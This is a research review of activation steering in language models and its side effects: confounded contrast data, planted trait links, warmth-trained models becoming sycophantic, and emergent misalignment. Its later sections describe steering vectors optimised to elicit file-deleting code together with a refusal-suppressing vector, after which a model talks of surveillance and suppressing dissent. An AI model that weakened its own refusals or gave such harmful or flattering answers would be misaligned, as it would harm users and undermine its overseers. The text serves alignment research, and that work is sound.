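| Measured perspective | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|
| Normative judgment (moral dilemmas only) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Social behaviors | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
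| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Refusal | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |

Social behaviors and normative judgment changed most, and reasoning changed by less than 2% in every case. Weakening refusal caused the widest spillover. It affected nearly every other perspective, and social behaviors most. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports that vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness also weakened models' safety behavior.

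Part of the contrast between social behaviors and reasoning may come from the size of the tests. Each social-behavior test has about 110 prompts, while the two reasoning tests have 448 and 500. If steering flipped 10% of the answers, with each flip equally likely to help or hurt, the score would typically move by 3.0 points on 110 prompts but only 1.4 on 500. This random movement could account for a good part of the 4.2 and 3.7 points in the table, because the formula doesn't subtract it.

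The tests also differ in format, since the reasoning tests ask for a single letter, while the social tests score up to 64 tokens of free text, where tone and attitude can show. GPT-4o judges the free-text replies. An earlier study found moderately good agreement between this judge and people (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues advise treating the social results as trends rather than precise measurements.

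Scores on another test, of reasoning over long documents, also changed little, but they had little room to fall. Llama started at 26.1%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions.

### Opposite political shifts

Steering against intrinsic hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. The contrast examples came from the same datasets, so a confound that both models represented the same way should have shifted both in the same direction. The opposite shifts therefore seem to reflect a difference between the models.

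Another possible explanation is that the coefficients differed between models. For PCA, the search selected −3 in Gemma and +1 in Llama, so the two models were steered in opposite directions along the same contrast. This can't explain every method's results, because CAA's coefficient was −3 in both models.

The political score is also a poor guide to what the models would write. Across the standard steering runs, 35% of Gemma's answers and 67% of Llama's were not among the permitted choices. The score is therefore based on the relative probabilities of the two answer letters, so it can shift even if the model's written reply is the same invalid answer as before.

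### Two methods for the same hallucination measure

No method was best at reducing hallucination in all three models. Each number in the table is effectiveness divided by entanglement, so a higher number means more of the intended improvement relative to side effects. A negative number means hallucination got worse.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
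| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations, the typical side effect was larger than the intended change, so the ratio of intended change to side effect was below 1. A high ratio doesn't guarantee a useful effect. LAT reduced bias in Qwen only slightly, but its ratio was 8.37 because its side effects were even smaller.

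In Llama, CAA and PCA both reduced extrinsic hallucination, improving accuracy by roughly 50% relative to the unsteered model. PCA also reduced intrinsic hallucination and improved some social behaviors, while CAA made intrinsic hallucination worse.

CAA and PCA both reduced extrinsic hallucination in Llama but had different effects on intrinsic hallucination, so the spillover depends at least partly on the steering method. Testing only CAA could have wrongly suggested that reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama necessarily increases the other.

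Bad data isn't the only possible cause of the spillover. Llama may have several ways of making fewer factual errors, each with its own links to other behaviors. One vector might make the model more cautious, which would help when a passage doesn't contain the answer. Another might make it rely more on remembered facts, which would hurt when the passage contradicts them. Both vectors could then reflect real links in the model, or one or both could contain a confound.

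The methods also differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to the vectors alone:

| | CAA | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast data | Rewritten as two-choice questions | Original question format |
| Direction | Difference in means | First principal component |
| Layer | 16 | 14 |
| Coefficient | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens steered | Those after the user's instruction | All, including the prompt |

The last difference could matter a lot for intrinsic hallucination, because the passage is part of the prompt. PCA changes the activations while the model reads the passage, whereas CAA changes them only afterward. The same vector might therefore have opposite effects when applied in these two ways.

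The equal coefficients don't guarantee equal steering strength, because activations may have larger norms at one layer than at the other, and PCA steers more tokens.

Chance may have influenced the choice of layer and coefficient too. On the 200 validation questions for extrinsic hallucination, Llama answered 23 correctly with the best CAA setting and 17 with the best DIM setting. The team compared about 50 combinations for CAA, so a few lucky answers could have decided which one they used and therefore which side effects they saw.

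A cleaner experiment would apply each vector in turn at the same layer, to the same tokens and with the same strength. Side effects that changed with the vector would be due to its contents, while those that stayed the same would be due to how it was applied. The benchmark's code has interchangeable components, which should make this test possible, but Siu and colleagues don't report one.

They list several possible reasons why the methods differ but say their data can't show which are right. Methods based on a difference in means may work best when one direction cleanly divides the two groups of examples. PCA and LAT may capture broader concepts but also more unrelated variation. Steering fewer tokens may limit both the intended effect and the spillover. They argue that no single explanation is enough, because the methods' ranking changes with the perspective being steered.

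Different steering methods can also have the same side effects. Steering Llama toward better moral judgments with either ACE or CAA reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. The two methods apply their directions differently, so this pattern is less likely to come from how the steering is applied. But both directions are differences in means computed from the same moral dilemmas, so the pattern could reflect either a real link in Llama between moral judgment and these other behaviors or a confound in the dilemmas.

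Siu and colleagues hypothesize that the spillover may come from superposition, in which a model represents many features with overlapping directions. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also attributes effects across categories of behavior to shared subspaces in the model.

### Limiting the change in output

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. KL divergence measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities, and is zero when they stay the same.

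Without this limit, steering against hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The limit may have excluded vectors with many unwanted features. A simpler explanation is that it excluded strong vectors. If every shift grows in proportion to the coefficient, doubling the coefficient doubles the entanglement score without changing the vector's direction.

The chosen settings support the simpler explanation in several cases. For intrinsic hallucination in Llama, PCA stayed at layer 14, but its coefficient rose from 1 to 3 when the team dropped the limit. For extrinsic hallucination, CAA and PCA both kept their layers, and their coefficients rose from 2 to 3.

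*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports how KL divergence grows with strength in a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Coefficient | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Random vector | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

Multiplying the coefficient by 4 multiplies the divergence by about 16 for both vectors, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the coefficient. A divergence limit of 0.1 would cap the coefficient between 20 and 25 for this steering vector and just above 30 for the random one. Because such a limit restricts the coefficient in any direction, lower entanglement under the limit doesn't show whether the side effects came from the contrast data or from the model.

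### Steering only on selected prompts

Conditional steering applies its change only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. A vector against hallucination might act on factual questions but not on a request for a poem. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering without the KL limit. For hallucination, this setting was typically the most effective, and it increased entanglement only slightly compared with the standard setting.

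The improvement suggests that much of the entanglement comes from applying the vector to prompts that don't need it. Suppose a vector lowers a politeness score by 10 points whenever it is active. If conditional steering activates it on only 20% of the politeness prompts, the average loss is 2 points, though the loss on those prompts is still 10. Conditional steering doesn't change the vector's contents or the model's internal links, so both explanations of spillover predict the same improvement.

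Conditional steering can also select prompts poorly. On bias, Siu and colleagues found that it activated steering too often, because the bias prompts resembled ordinary instructions. For PCA and extrinsic hallucination in Llama, the selection rule had an F1 score of 0.711. F1 rises when a rule catches more of the intended prompts and falls when it raises more false alarms. If the team tuned the rule on the validation data, which had 200 factual questions and 171 ordinary instructions, a rule that steered on every prompt would have scored about 0.70, so the selection rule would have barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

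Some damage remained even with better selection. Conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination left Llama more biased, less moral in its choices and more willing to answer harmful requests. Learning more about the cause would require examining only the prompts that were steered and comparing vectors built from different contrast data.

### A bias score that hid the wrong change

A score for the steered behavior can fail to reveal spillover. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate score did not show this difference.

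An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an unsteered model chooses a stereotyped answer 40% of the time, a fair answer 40% of the time and an irrelevant one 20% of the time. Steering reduces the irrelevant answers to 5% and raises the fair ones to 55%. A test that reports only the share of fair answers would show a 15-point gain and suggest less bias, but the model still chooses the stereotype 40% of the time. Reporting all three shares would show that the gain came from fewer irrelevant answers.

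Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in a few directions, making largely unrelated behaviors harder to steer separately. If so, spillover would depend on how training changed the model. But fine-tuning can also change any steering vector computed from the model's activations, even if the contrast data stays the same. Testing one fixed vector in the model before and after fine-tuning would help separate this change from a change in how the model responds to the vector.

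## Links between behaviors that the model learned in training

Some traits occur together in text written by people. Someone who writes warmly may also avoid contradicting others, and a model trained to predict such text may learn to link the two traits. If it does, a steering vector for one could bring out the other even if the contrast data had no flaws.

### Characters in the training text

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Working out what kind of person is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so training may push a model to represent whole characters. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, the first stage of training, on general text. Later training brings out and refines one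 of them, the assistant.

Suppose a model has learned that 80% of warm speakers agree with a mistaken friend, but only 30% of blunt speakers do. If the model is equally likely to write as a warm or a blunt speaker, it will agree 55% of the time. A steering vector that raises the probability of a warm speaker to 90% also raises the rate of agreement, to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The vector changes only how likely the speaker is to be warm, so the extra 20 points come from the link between warmth and agreement that the model learned in training.

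Some evidence suggests that models treat the assistant as one character among others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters gave the assistant some of those characters' traits, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what the assistant is like. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained models on written descriptions of a desired character, such as a loving one. The models then chose traits like arrogance less often, although the descriptions covered only desired behavior. Part of that drop comes from the study's use of Elo scores, which are based on pairwise choices. Some traits must fall when others rise, but the scoring method doesn't determine which ones.

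None of this shows that a particular case of spillover comes from the training text. To show that, an experimenter has to control the text used to train the model.

### Planting a link

*Behavioral Couplings*, by Hahm, Jin and colleagues, uses three invented characters, each with a pair of traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

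For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents in the style of encyclopedia entries, news articles, novels and so on. The team mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the words, as in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait. The questions for Acaciawl, for example, were about favorite animals, and every answer was the owl. Finally, they asked the model ten questions about the second trait (for Acaciawl, favorite trees), sampled ten answers to each, and had an LLM judge count the answers that showed it.

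The second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after both stages, depending on the character and the model (Qwen3.5-9B or gpt-oss-20B). It never appeared after either stage alone. Two judges from other companies gave nearly the same results.

The second trait also depended on which behavior the second stage taught. After fine-tuning to prefer eagles or cats, the document-trained Qwen model named the acacia in at most 9% of answers. Across all three characters, the second trait appeared in 0% to 10% of answers after training on a similar but different first trait, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the character's actual first trait.

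Links could also form in a chain. The team added documents that linked the second trait to a third, such as a love of acacias to a love of the Korean city of Gumi, without mentioning owls. Training the model to prefer owls then made it name Gumi as its favorite city in every answer. For Quanquer and Ducky, the third trait appeared in 71% and 64% of answers. Someone searching the training text for the source of such a link would find no document that contains both the first and third traits.

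The links didn't always work in both directions. Training on the second trait brought out the first in 100% of answers for Acaciawl, 97% for Quanquer and 0% for Ducky. Hahm and colleagues suggest that Ducky's training answers, which discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice, taught the model not to sound like a duck. Whatever the cause, one-way effects like those in Ong and colleagues' matrix could reflect a real link in the model.

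### Steering along a planted link

The steering test used Qwen3.5-9B after training on the documents but before any fine-tuning on a single trait. To build the owl vector, the team had the model answer questions under five system prompts that called for a love of owls and five that called for something else, such as a love of eagles. They discarded answers that didn't follow the prompt, then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations over the words of the remaining answers. They then asked the model about trees while adding the vector to one layer at a time, testing all 32 layers and a range of strengths.

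The table shows how often the second trait appeared. The steering rows give the best result over all layers and strengths.

| How the team brought out the first trait | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, average of three wordings | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steering vector | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Steering vector with the second trait's direction removed | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Prompt or vector in a model that had not read the documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

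The last row matters most because it tests whether the owl answers alone could explain the result. They might have happened to contain words about forests, and any model pushed toward forests might name more trees. The team therefore rebuilt the vector from the same answers in the original Qwen model and repeated the test at every layer. The second trait never appeared, so the contrast data could not have produced the effect by itself, and the model also had to be trained on the documents.

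However, this control changes both the model's weights and the vector. Training on the documents may have changed how the model represents owls, so that the owl vector now contains something about acacias, or it may have changed the later layers, so that an ordinary owl vector now leads to acacias. Putting the original model's vector into the document-trained model would distinguish these possibilities, but the team doesn't report that test.

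At each layer, the team built a vector for the second trait in the same way and subtracted the projection onto it, as in the orthogonalization experiments described earlier. The changes in the table are no larger than one answer in ten, so removing the second trait's direction made no clear difference. This fits the persona explanation, in which the vector activates a character and later layers supply the character's other traits, but the link could also run through a direction that the second vector missed.

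The effect appeared only at some layers and strengths, and the percentages for steering are less precise than they look. Each is the highest rate found across many settings, with only ten answers per setting, and the highest of many small samples tends to overstate the true rate. If the true rate were 50% at each of 20 settings, the highest observed rate would be 70% or more in about 98% of such experiments. Luck can't explain why the effect exists, since the original model stayed at zero throughout a similar search, but these maxima don't show how strong the link would be at a setting chosen in advance.

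### How planted links differ from natural ones

The experiment shows that training text can link behaviors and that a steering vector can then reveal the link, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

The planted links were unusually clean compared with those in ordinary text, where many warm people contradict their friends. The instructions for Acaciawl's documents described the love of owls and acacias as a marker of the character and said that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The documents themselves therefore taught the model some of the selectivity that the team later found. Quanquer's documents also gave a reason for the link, which was that the alien studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity.

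The training data was also highly concentrated. About half the words in the first stage came from documents about one character, and the tests followed soon afterward. A link that arose naturally would have to form from examples scattered among trillions of words, then persist through the training that turns a model into an assistant. Hahm and colleagues leave realistic pretraining data to future work.

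The model learns natural links from far more text, however. The best evidence about them comes from experiments that change one trait without a steering vector and then measure others.

### Asking for a concise answer

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, studied 12 adjectives that researchers often put into chatbot prompts, such as "friendly", "concise" and "expert". They gave three models instructions such as "be concise" and compared each reply with one written without a style instruction. A judge decided which reply showed more of each of the 12 qualities. A win rate of 50% for the instructed replies means that the instruction made no difference to that quality.

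Asking for conciseness lowered the win rate for expertise to 25.6% and for helpfulness to 23.2%. As with steering, some effects were asymmetric. Asking for expertise raised judged efficiency to 66.0%, but asking for efficiency lowered judged expertise to between 34% and 38% (the paper gives two figures).

No steering vector was involved, so flaws in a vector can't explain these results. But the link may be weak evidence about how models represent expertise. A short reply has less room for the details that make a writer look expert. A judge that equates length with knowledge would also produce this result, and the judge here, Qwen3-8B, was a small model and one of the three that wrote the replies.

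The team then tried to restore expertise with a steering vector in Llama-3-8B.

| Instruction or intervention | Judged concise | Judged expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Concise" in the prompt | 81% | 28% |
| "Concise and expert" in the prompt | 48% | 71% |
| "Concise" in the prompt, expertise vector added | 37% | 66% |

Prompting and steering both recovered expertise but made answers less concise. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the two styles are deeply entangled, but the two methods are not independent. The expertise vector came from comparing expert-style replies with ordinary ones. If the expert-style replies were longer, the vector would also capture length, and adding it would make answers less concise.

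### Training a model to be warm

The link between warmth and sycophancy has stronger support. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the models on factual and medical questions.

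On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user also stated a false belief. Only that increase of about 4 points reflects extra agreement with the user. The rest is a loss of accuracy that occurred even when the user stated no false belief. On questions without a false belief, the gap also widened when users said they were sad, to 11.9 points.

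Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other causes. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the fine-tuning had not simply damaged them. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The team also fine-tuned three models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models mostly kept their accuracy or improved, with error rates changing by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point drop.

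Their hypothesis closely resembles the persona explanation. They argue that warm language often goes with accommodating behavior in human writing, and that a model that learns more of one also picks up the other. They also suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when scoring answers during the model's earlier training. In either case, the model would have learned the link before anyone built a steering vector.

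The fine-tuning data may have contained the link too. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o, which were to offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write as the user's most supportive friend. A model could easily generalize from validating feelings to endorsing false claims, even though the two are different. Comparison with the cold version can't separate the effect of warmth from that of validation, because the cold version's instructions removed both. The 2026 paper includes the caveat that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

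Training on warm replies that politely correct the user would be a better test. If accuracy still fell, the drop would be hard to attribute to validating language. Ibrahim and colleagues propose such data as a possible remedy but don't report trying it.

### When prompting, fine-tuning and steering agree

The team also gave three of the models a system prompt with much the same warmth instructions. This raised errors too, though less consistently than fine-tuning had. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B.

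Agreement among fine-tuning, steering and prompting is useful because each method can go wrong in a different way. Fine-tuning can make a model forget things, a steering vector can push activations outside their normal range, and a prompt can make the model act out the literal words of the instruction. If all three methods link warmth to sycophancy, none of these problems is likely to explain the link on its own.

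But a flawed description of the trait can still affect all of the methods. The warmth instructions included validation, both in the system prompt and in the rewriting of the training data. A steering vector made by comparing replies with and without those instructions would also contain validation, and all three methods would then give the same result because of the flawed description. The problem is common because many researchers build their vectors from replies to style prompts.

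Agreement among the three methods would be stronger evidence if each used its own description of the trait, its own examples and its own judge. The methods could still produce the same result through different mechanisms inside the model, but a flaw in one set of materials could no longer explain all three results.

The steering evidence linking warmth to sycophancy is thin, because the warmth vector that Ogasawara and colleagues tested barely raised warmth. For traits in general, Hunter and colleagues found only moderate agreement among system prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one model.

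The planted links are the clearest case of agreement between fine-tuning, prompting and steering. All three brought out the second trait in the model trained on the documents, and none did so in the original model. The methods again used the same descriptions of each trait, but the original model's results show that the descriptions alone were not enough to produce the effect.

### Broad misalignment from a single example

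Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a chatbot to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a 2025 blog post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky asked whether a different kind of steering vector, built without contrast data, could have the same effect.

He asked Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct for a simple web server and gave it the first lines of the code. Then he used gradient descent to adjust a vector step by step until adding it made the model likely to continue with a harmful snippet, such as a command that deletes every file on the server. He built four vectors this way, each for a different snippet. Steering with them often made the model refuse to answer, so he added a second vector that suppressed refusal.

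With the vectors active, the model answered open questions from the earlier fine-tuning study. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often wrote about surveillance and suppression. The table shows how many answers out of 100 contained a given string of letters, with the range over the four vectors.

| Question | String | Harmful code and anti-refusal vectors | Anti-refusal vector only | No steering |
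|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of the world | "surveil" | 2–27 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruler of the world | "suppress" | 3–19 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender roles | "nurturing" | 2–33 | 26 | 0 |
| Gender roles | "emotional" | 1–25 | 18 | 0 |

The answers about ruling the world changed only when a harmful-code vector was present. But stereotyped words about gender were almost as common with the anti-refusal vector alone, so this part of the change may have nothing to do with code.

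It is hard to attribute these results to an imbalance between two groups of examples, because the method didn't use groups. They suggest that the model has some general representation of harmful behavior that a single piece of malicious code can activate. Dunefsky says less obviously malicious code did not seem to have this effect, though he calls that observation anecdotal. A vector optimized for a harmless but equally surprising snippet would have been a useful control.

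The cosine similarities among the four vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, far above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions but too low to suggest a single "misalignment direction". A fifth vector, made to produce a violent sentence in plain English, had similarities of only 0.08 to 0.11 with the other four. Several directions can have much the same effect, as with the role vectors that reduce sycophancy.

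With one of the vectors, moderate steering produced talk of suppressing dissent, while stronger steering also changed the type of response, producing code and talk of hacking. Dunefsky suggests, in what he calls an extremely speculative explanation, that the model expresses the parts of the vector that fit the question. When someone asks about ruling the world, only the malice in "write malicious code" would fit. At high strength, the vector's influence would outweigh the question's, and the model would write code as well.

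### Later tests

Later work supports the general finding with a different experiment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompts. Adding this average to the original model's activations made it comply with many kinds of harmful requests unrelated to code. The effect appeared in several model families, but its size depended heavily on the model and the layer.

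This is a different kind of vector because it captures whatever the fine-tuning changed, including any broad misalignment, so it can't show that one example is enough. Dunefsky mainly looked for harmful ideas in answers to innocent questions, whereas Cao and colleagues mainly counted harmful answers to harmful requests. A model can fail their test just by refusing less, and they note that Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusal in 2025 using random vectors.

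Korznikov and colleagues found that the vectors they tested transferred little between domains, but a 2025 paper by Dunefsky and Cohan again found that vectors for vulnerable code led to harmful answers outside coding. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives a clearer but more artificial case. In models trained on small synthetic worlds, a single direction could cause broad misalignment but only partly reverse it.

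### Persona vectors

The persona explanation also has its own steering method, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompted a model to show or suppress a trait and took the difference between its activations in the two cases. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes their results for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors predicted how a model's personality would shift after fine-tuning on narrow data. Adding a vector during generation brought out the unwanted behavior, and subtracting the vector suppressed it.

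According to *Where is the Mind?*, a model trained on insecure code moves toward "evil" because shifting its whole character is an easier way to fit the data than learning one bad coding habit. Such a shift would then change many behaviors at once, as one would expect if the model had learned them as a group.

Some of this breadth, however, follows from the broad meaning of the word "evil". A vector built by asking a model to be evil should make its answers worse on almost any subject, so under the definition of spillover used here, much of that change belongs to the steered behavior. More surprisingly, narrow fine-tuning moves a model along the same direction, but that doesn't show how much steering toward evil would change sycophancy or hallucination.

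If models learn such groups from human text, the directions should exist before assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that persona vectors form during pretraining and change most early on. The traits also changed in character. For example, sadism at first became a larger part of "evil", and indirect forms of sycophancy declined. The vectors came from text that the models wrote, so some of the apparent change may be in the contrast data rather than in the model.

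*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering vectors express some traits poorly. It also reports that using them to detect traits in training data, one purpose of persona vectors, is likely to be unreliable when the data differs much from the examples used to build the vector. But a failed vector doesn't prove that the model lacks the trait. When the usual procedure could not extract a direction from one model, Zeng and colleagues recovered it using a vector from a related, fine-tuned version.

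## How to tell a model's structure from a dataset artifact

Someone who finds that a steering vector for behavior A also changes behavior B may reason like this:

1. Steering toward A changed B.
2. The vector contains only A.
3. The test didn't produce the change.
4. Unnatural activations didn't produce it either.
5. So the model links A and B.

The conclusion follows if the first four statements are true, but each of them can fail.

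The first fails if the change in B is noise or general damage to the model, or if B is part of what A means. The third fails if, for example, the vector pushes the model toward a particular answer letter.

The second is the hardest to establish, because a difference in means also picks up any confound in the contrast data. A statistic that could show a vector is free of confounds would help. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) studied a promising candidate, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across six models and 38 datasets, vectors with a higher ratio steered better (a correlation of 0.76). In synthetic data with a known true direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the vector matched that direction (a rank correlation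 of 0.91).

But the other features in the synthetic data were random noise. A confound occurs consistently with the behavior, so it can make a vector look cleaner while turning it away from the intended direction. Suppose the intended difference has length 1 and the variances add up to 2, so the ratio of squared length to total variance is 0.5. If every example with the behavior also has an unwanted feature of length 2, at right angles to the intended direction, and none of the other examples do, the squared length rises to 5 and the ratio to 2.5, but the vector's cosine similarity with the intended direction falls from 1 to 0.45.

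### Unnatural activations

Taken literally, the fourth statement can't depend on steered activations being natural, because they almost never are. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under fairly standard assumptions, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one that a prompt produces. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point almost surely lands between them. The result also covers difference-in-means vectors.

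An exact match is a very strict standard, however. An activation that misses a natural one by a billionth counts as unnatural, even though the model would probably behave the same way. How the later layers respond matters more. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from natural activations into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that stay dormant on ordinary text.

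For example, a unit in a later layer might lower the model's confidence whenever some number in the activation exceeds 10. If that number never exceeds 8 on ordinary text, the unit never fires there. Steering that raises the number from 7 to 12 would activate the unit and lower confidence through a connection that is in the weights but plays no part in the model's normal behavior.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described an effect of this kind in activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. Patching the direction had its effect by activating a dormant pathway, which patching the whole layer does not activate. The 2023 paper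 argues that the residual stream, where most steering is done, is less prone to this problem.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four language models and tested whether they could detect when an intervention, such as adding a difference in means, worked through one. Two common measures of how far an activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing on one of the two tasks and little better than guessing on the other. If anything, interventions that used a planted pathway produced activations closer to natural ones than other interventions did.

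A second method worked better. It reruns the model with every later neuron held within the range seen in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. This usually exposed the planted pathways, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on abnormal neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, but there the experimenters had excluded the most natural directions and used optimization to search for others that worked. These results suggest that dormant pathways are a minor worry for ordinary difference-in-means vectors. But the tasks were choices between two words, such as "he" and "she", and the results could differ for a change in corrigibility.

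### Five checks

The table shows what three explanations predict for the change in B.

| Check | Confound in the contrast data | Link inside the model | Artifact of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the vector from independent data | Shrinks, unless the new data has the same confound | Returns | Usually returns if the test stays the same |
| Balance the suspected confound | Shrinks | Remains | Remains, unless the confound is the answer format |
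| Re-encode the test | Remains | Remains | Shrinks or reverses |
| Prompt for A instead of steering | Absent, if the prompt doesn't also ask for the confound | Appears | Appears only in the faulty test |
| Change the model and keep the data | Similar in models that represent the confound alike | Can differ with training | Similar in models with the same answer habits |

No single check separates all three explanations. Re-encoding the test can expose an artifact, but it can't distinguish a confound from a real link, because the change should remain in either case.

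New data is independent only if it differs in more than its wording. A second set of 290 questions about software changes would repeat the topic of the first. The experimenter should also compare what the two vectors do instead of how closely they point the same way. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector that still worked on a second set of questions, although it wasn't aligned with the vector built from those questions. (The vectors came from different layers, which may explain part of the mismatch.)

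Besides balancing the labels, Yuan and Vlachos suggest controlling for a confound by removing from the vector the directions that produce the label words, or by adding examples with swapped labels. Removing directions is the riskiest of the three because it can also remove part of the intended behavior.

Prompting the model for A tests whether B changes when nothing is added to the activations. The prompt and the vector should change A by the same amount, because side effects tend to grow with the intended effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering and prompting this way in two models, and no steering method had a stronger intended effect than prompting without also having more side effects overall. So a side effect that appears only under steering may well come from the steering. A side effect that appears under both is better evidence that the model links A and B,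 provided that the prompt and the contrast data don't share a flawed description of A.

Changing the model is most informative when the experimenter knows which link changed, as in the planted-link experiment. Comparing two off-the-shelf models is less informative because they differ in many ways and may both have learned the same links from similar text.

### An invented audit

Suppose an auditor adds a corrigibility vector to a model and asks it 300 plain factual questions. After each answer, the model chooses between "I'm sure" and "I might be wrong", and the auditor converts the probabilities of the two choices into a confidence score from 0 to 10. The vector lowers the average score by 0.5 points.

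The auditor finds that 80% of the corrigible examples in the contrast data contain a hedge such as "I could be mistaken", compared with 30% of the others. The auditor rewrites the examples so that half of each group hedges, then builds a new vector, which lowers confidence by only 0.2 points. When the model answers in its own words and a judge rates its confidence on the same scale, the drop is again 0.2 points.

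| Vector | Two-choice test | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | Not tested |
| Balanced | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The auditor has to check that the balanced vector still raises corrigibility about as much as the original did before attributing the 0.3-point drop in the side effect to the hedges. If the original raised corrigibility by 2.0 points with a side effect of 0.5, and the balanced vector raises it by 1.9 with a side effect of 0.2, the side effect per point of corrigibility has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.11. But if the balanced vector raises corrigibility by only 0.8 points, the ratio is still 0.25, and balancing has only weakened the vector.

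The explanation can also be tested with a vector built only from hedged and unhedged versions of the same texts. The original imbalance in hedging was 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and it supposedly accounted for 0.3 points of the drop in confidence. The new vector has an imbalance of 1, so it should lower confidence by about 0.6 points at the same coefficient. If it lowers confidence by only 0.1, the rewriting probably changed something else that mattered.

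The table's empty cell, the original vector's effect on confidence in free text, also matters. A drop of 0.5 points there too would mean that the hedges affect what the model writes. A drop of only 0.2 would mean that the extra 0.3 exists only in the two-choice test, perhaps because the hedges pushed the model toward the words "I might be wrong".

If the balanced vector is equally strong and 0.2 is clearly larger than the effect of random vectors, the auditor can conclude that most of the original drop depended on something the rewriting changed, and that the remaining drop doesn't depend on the two-choice format.

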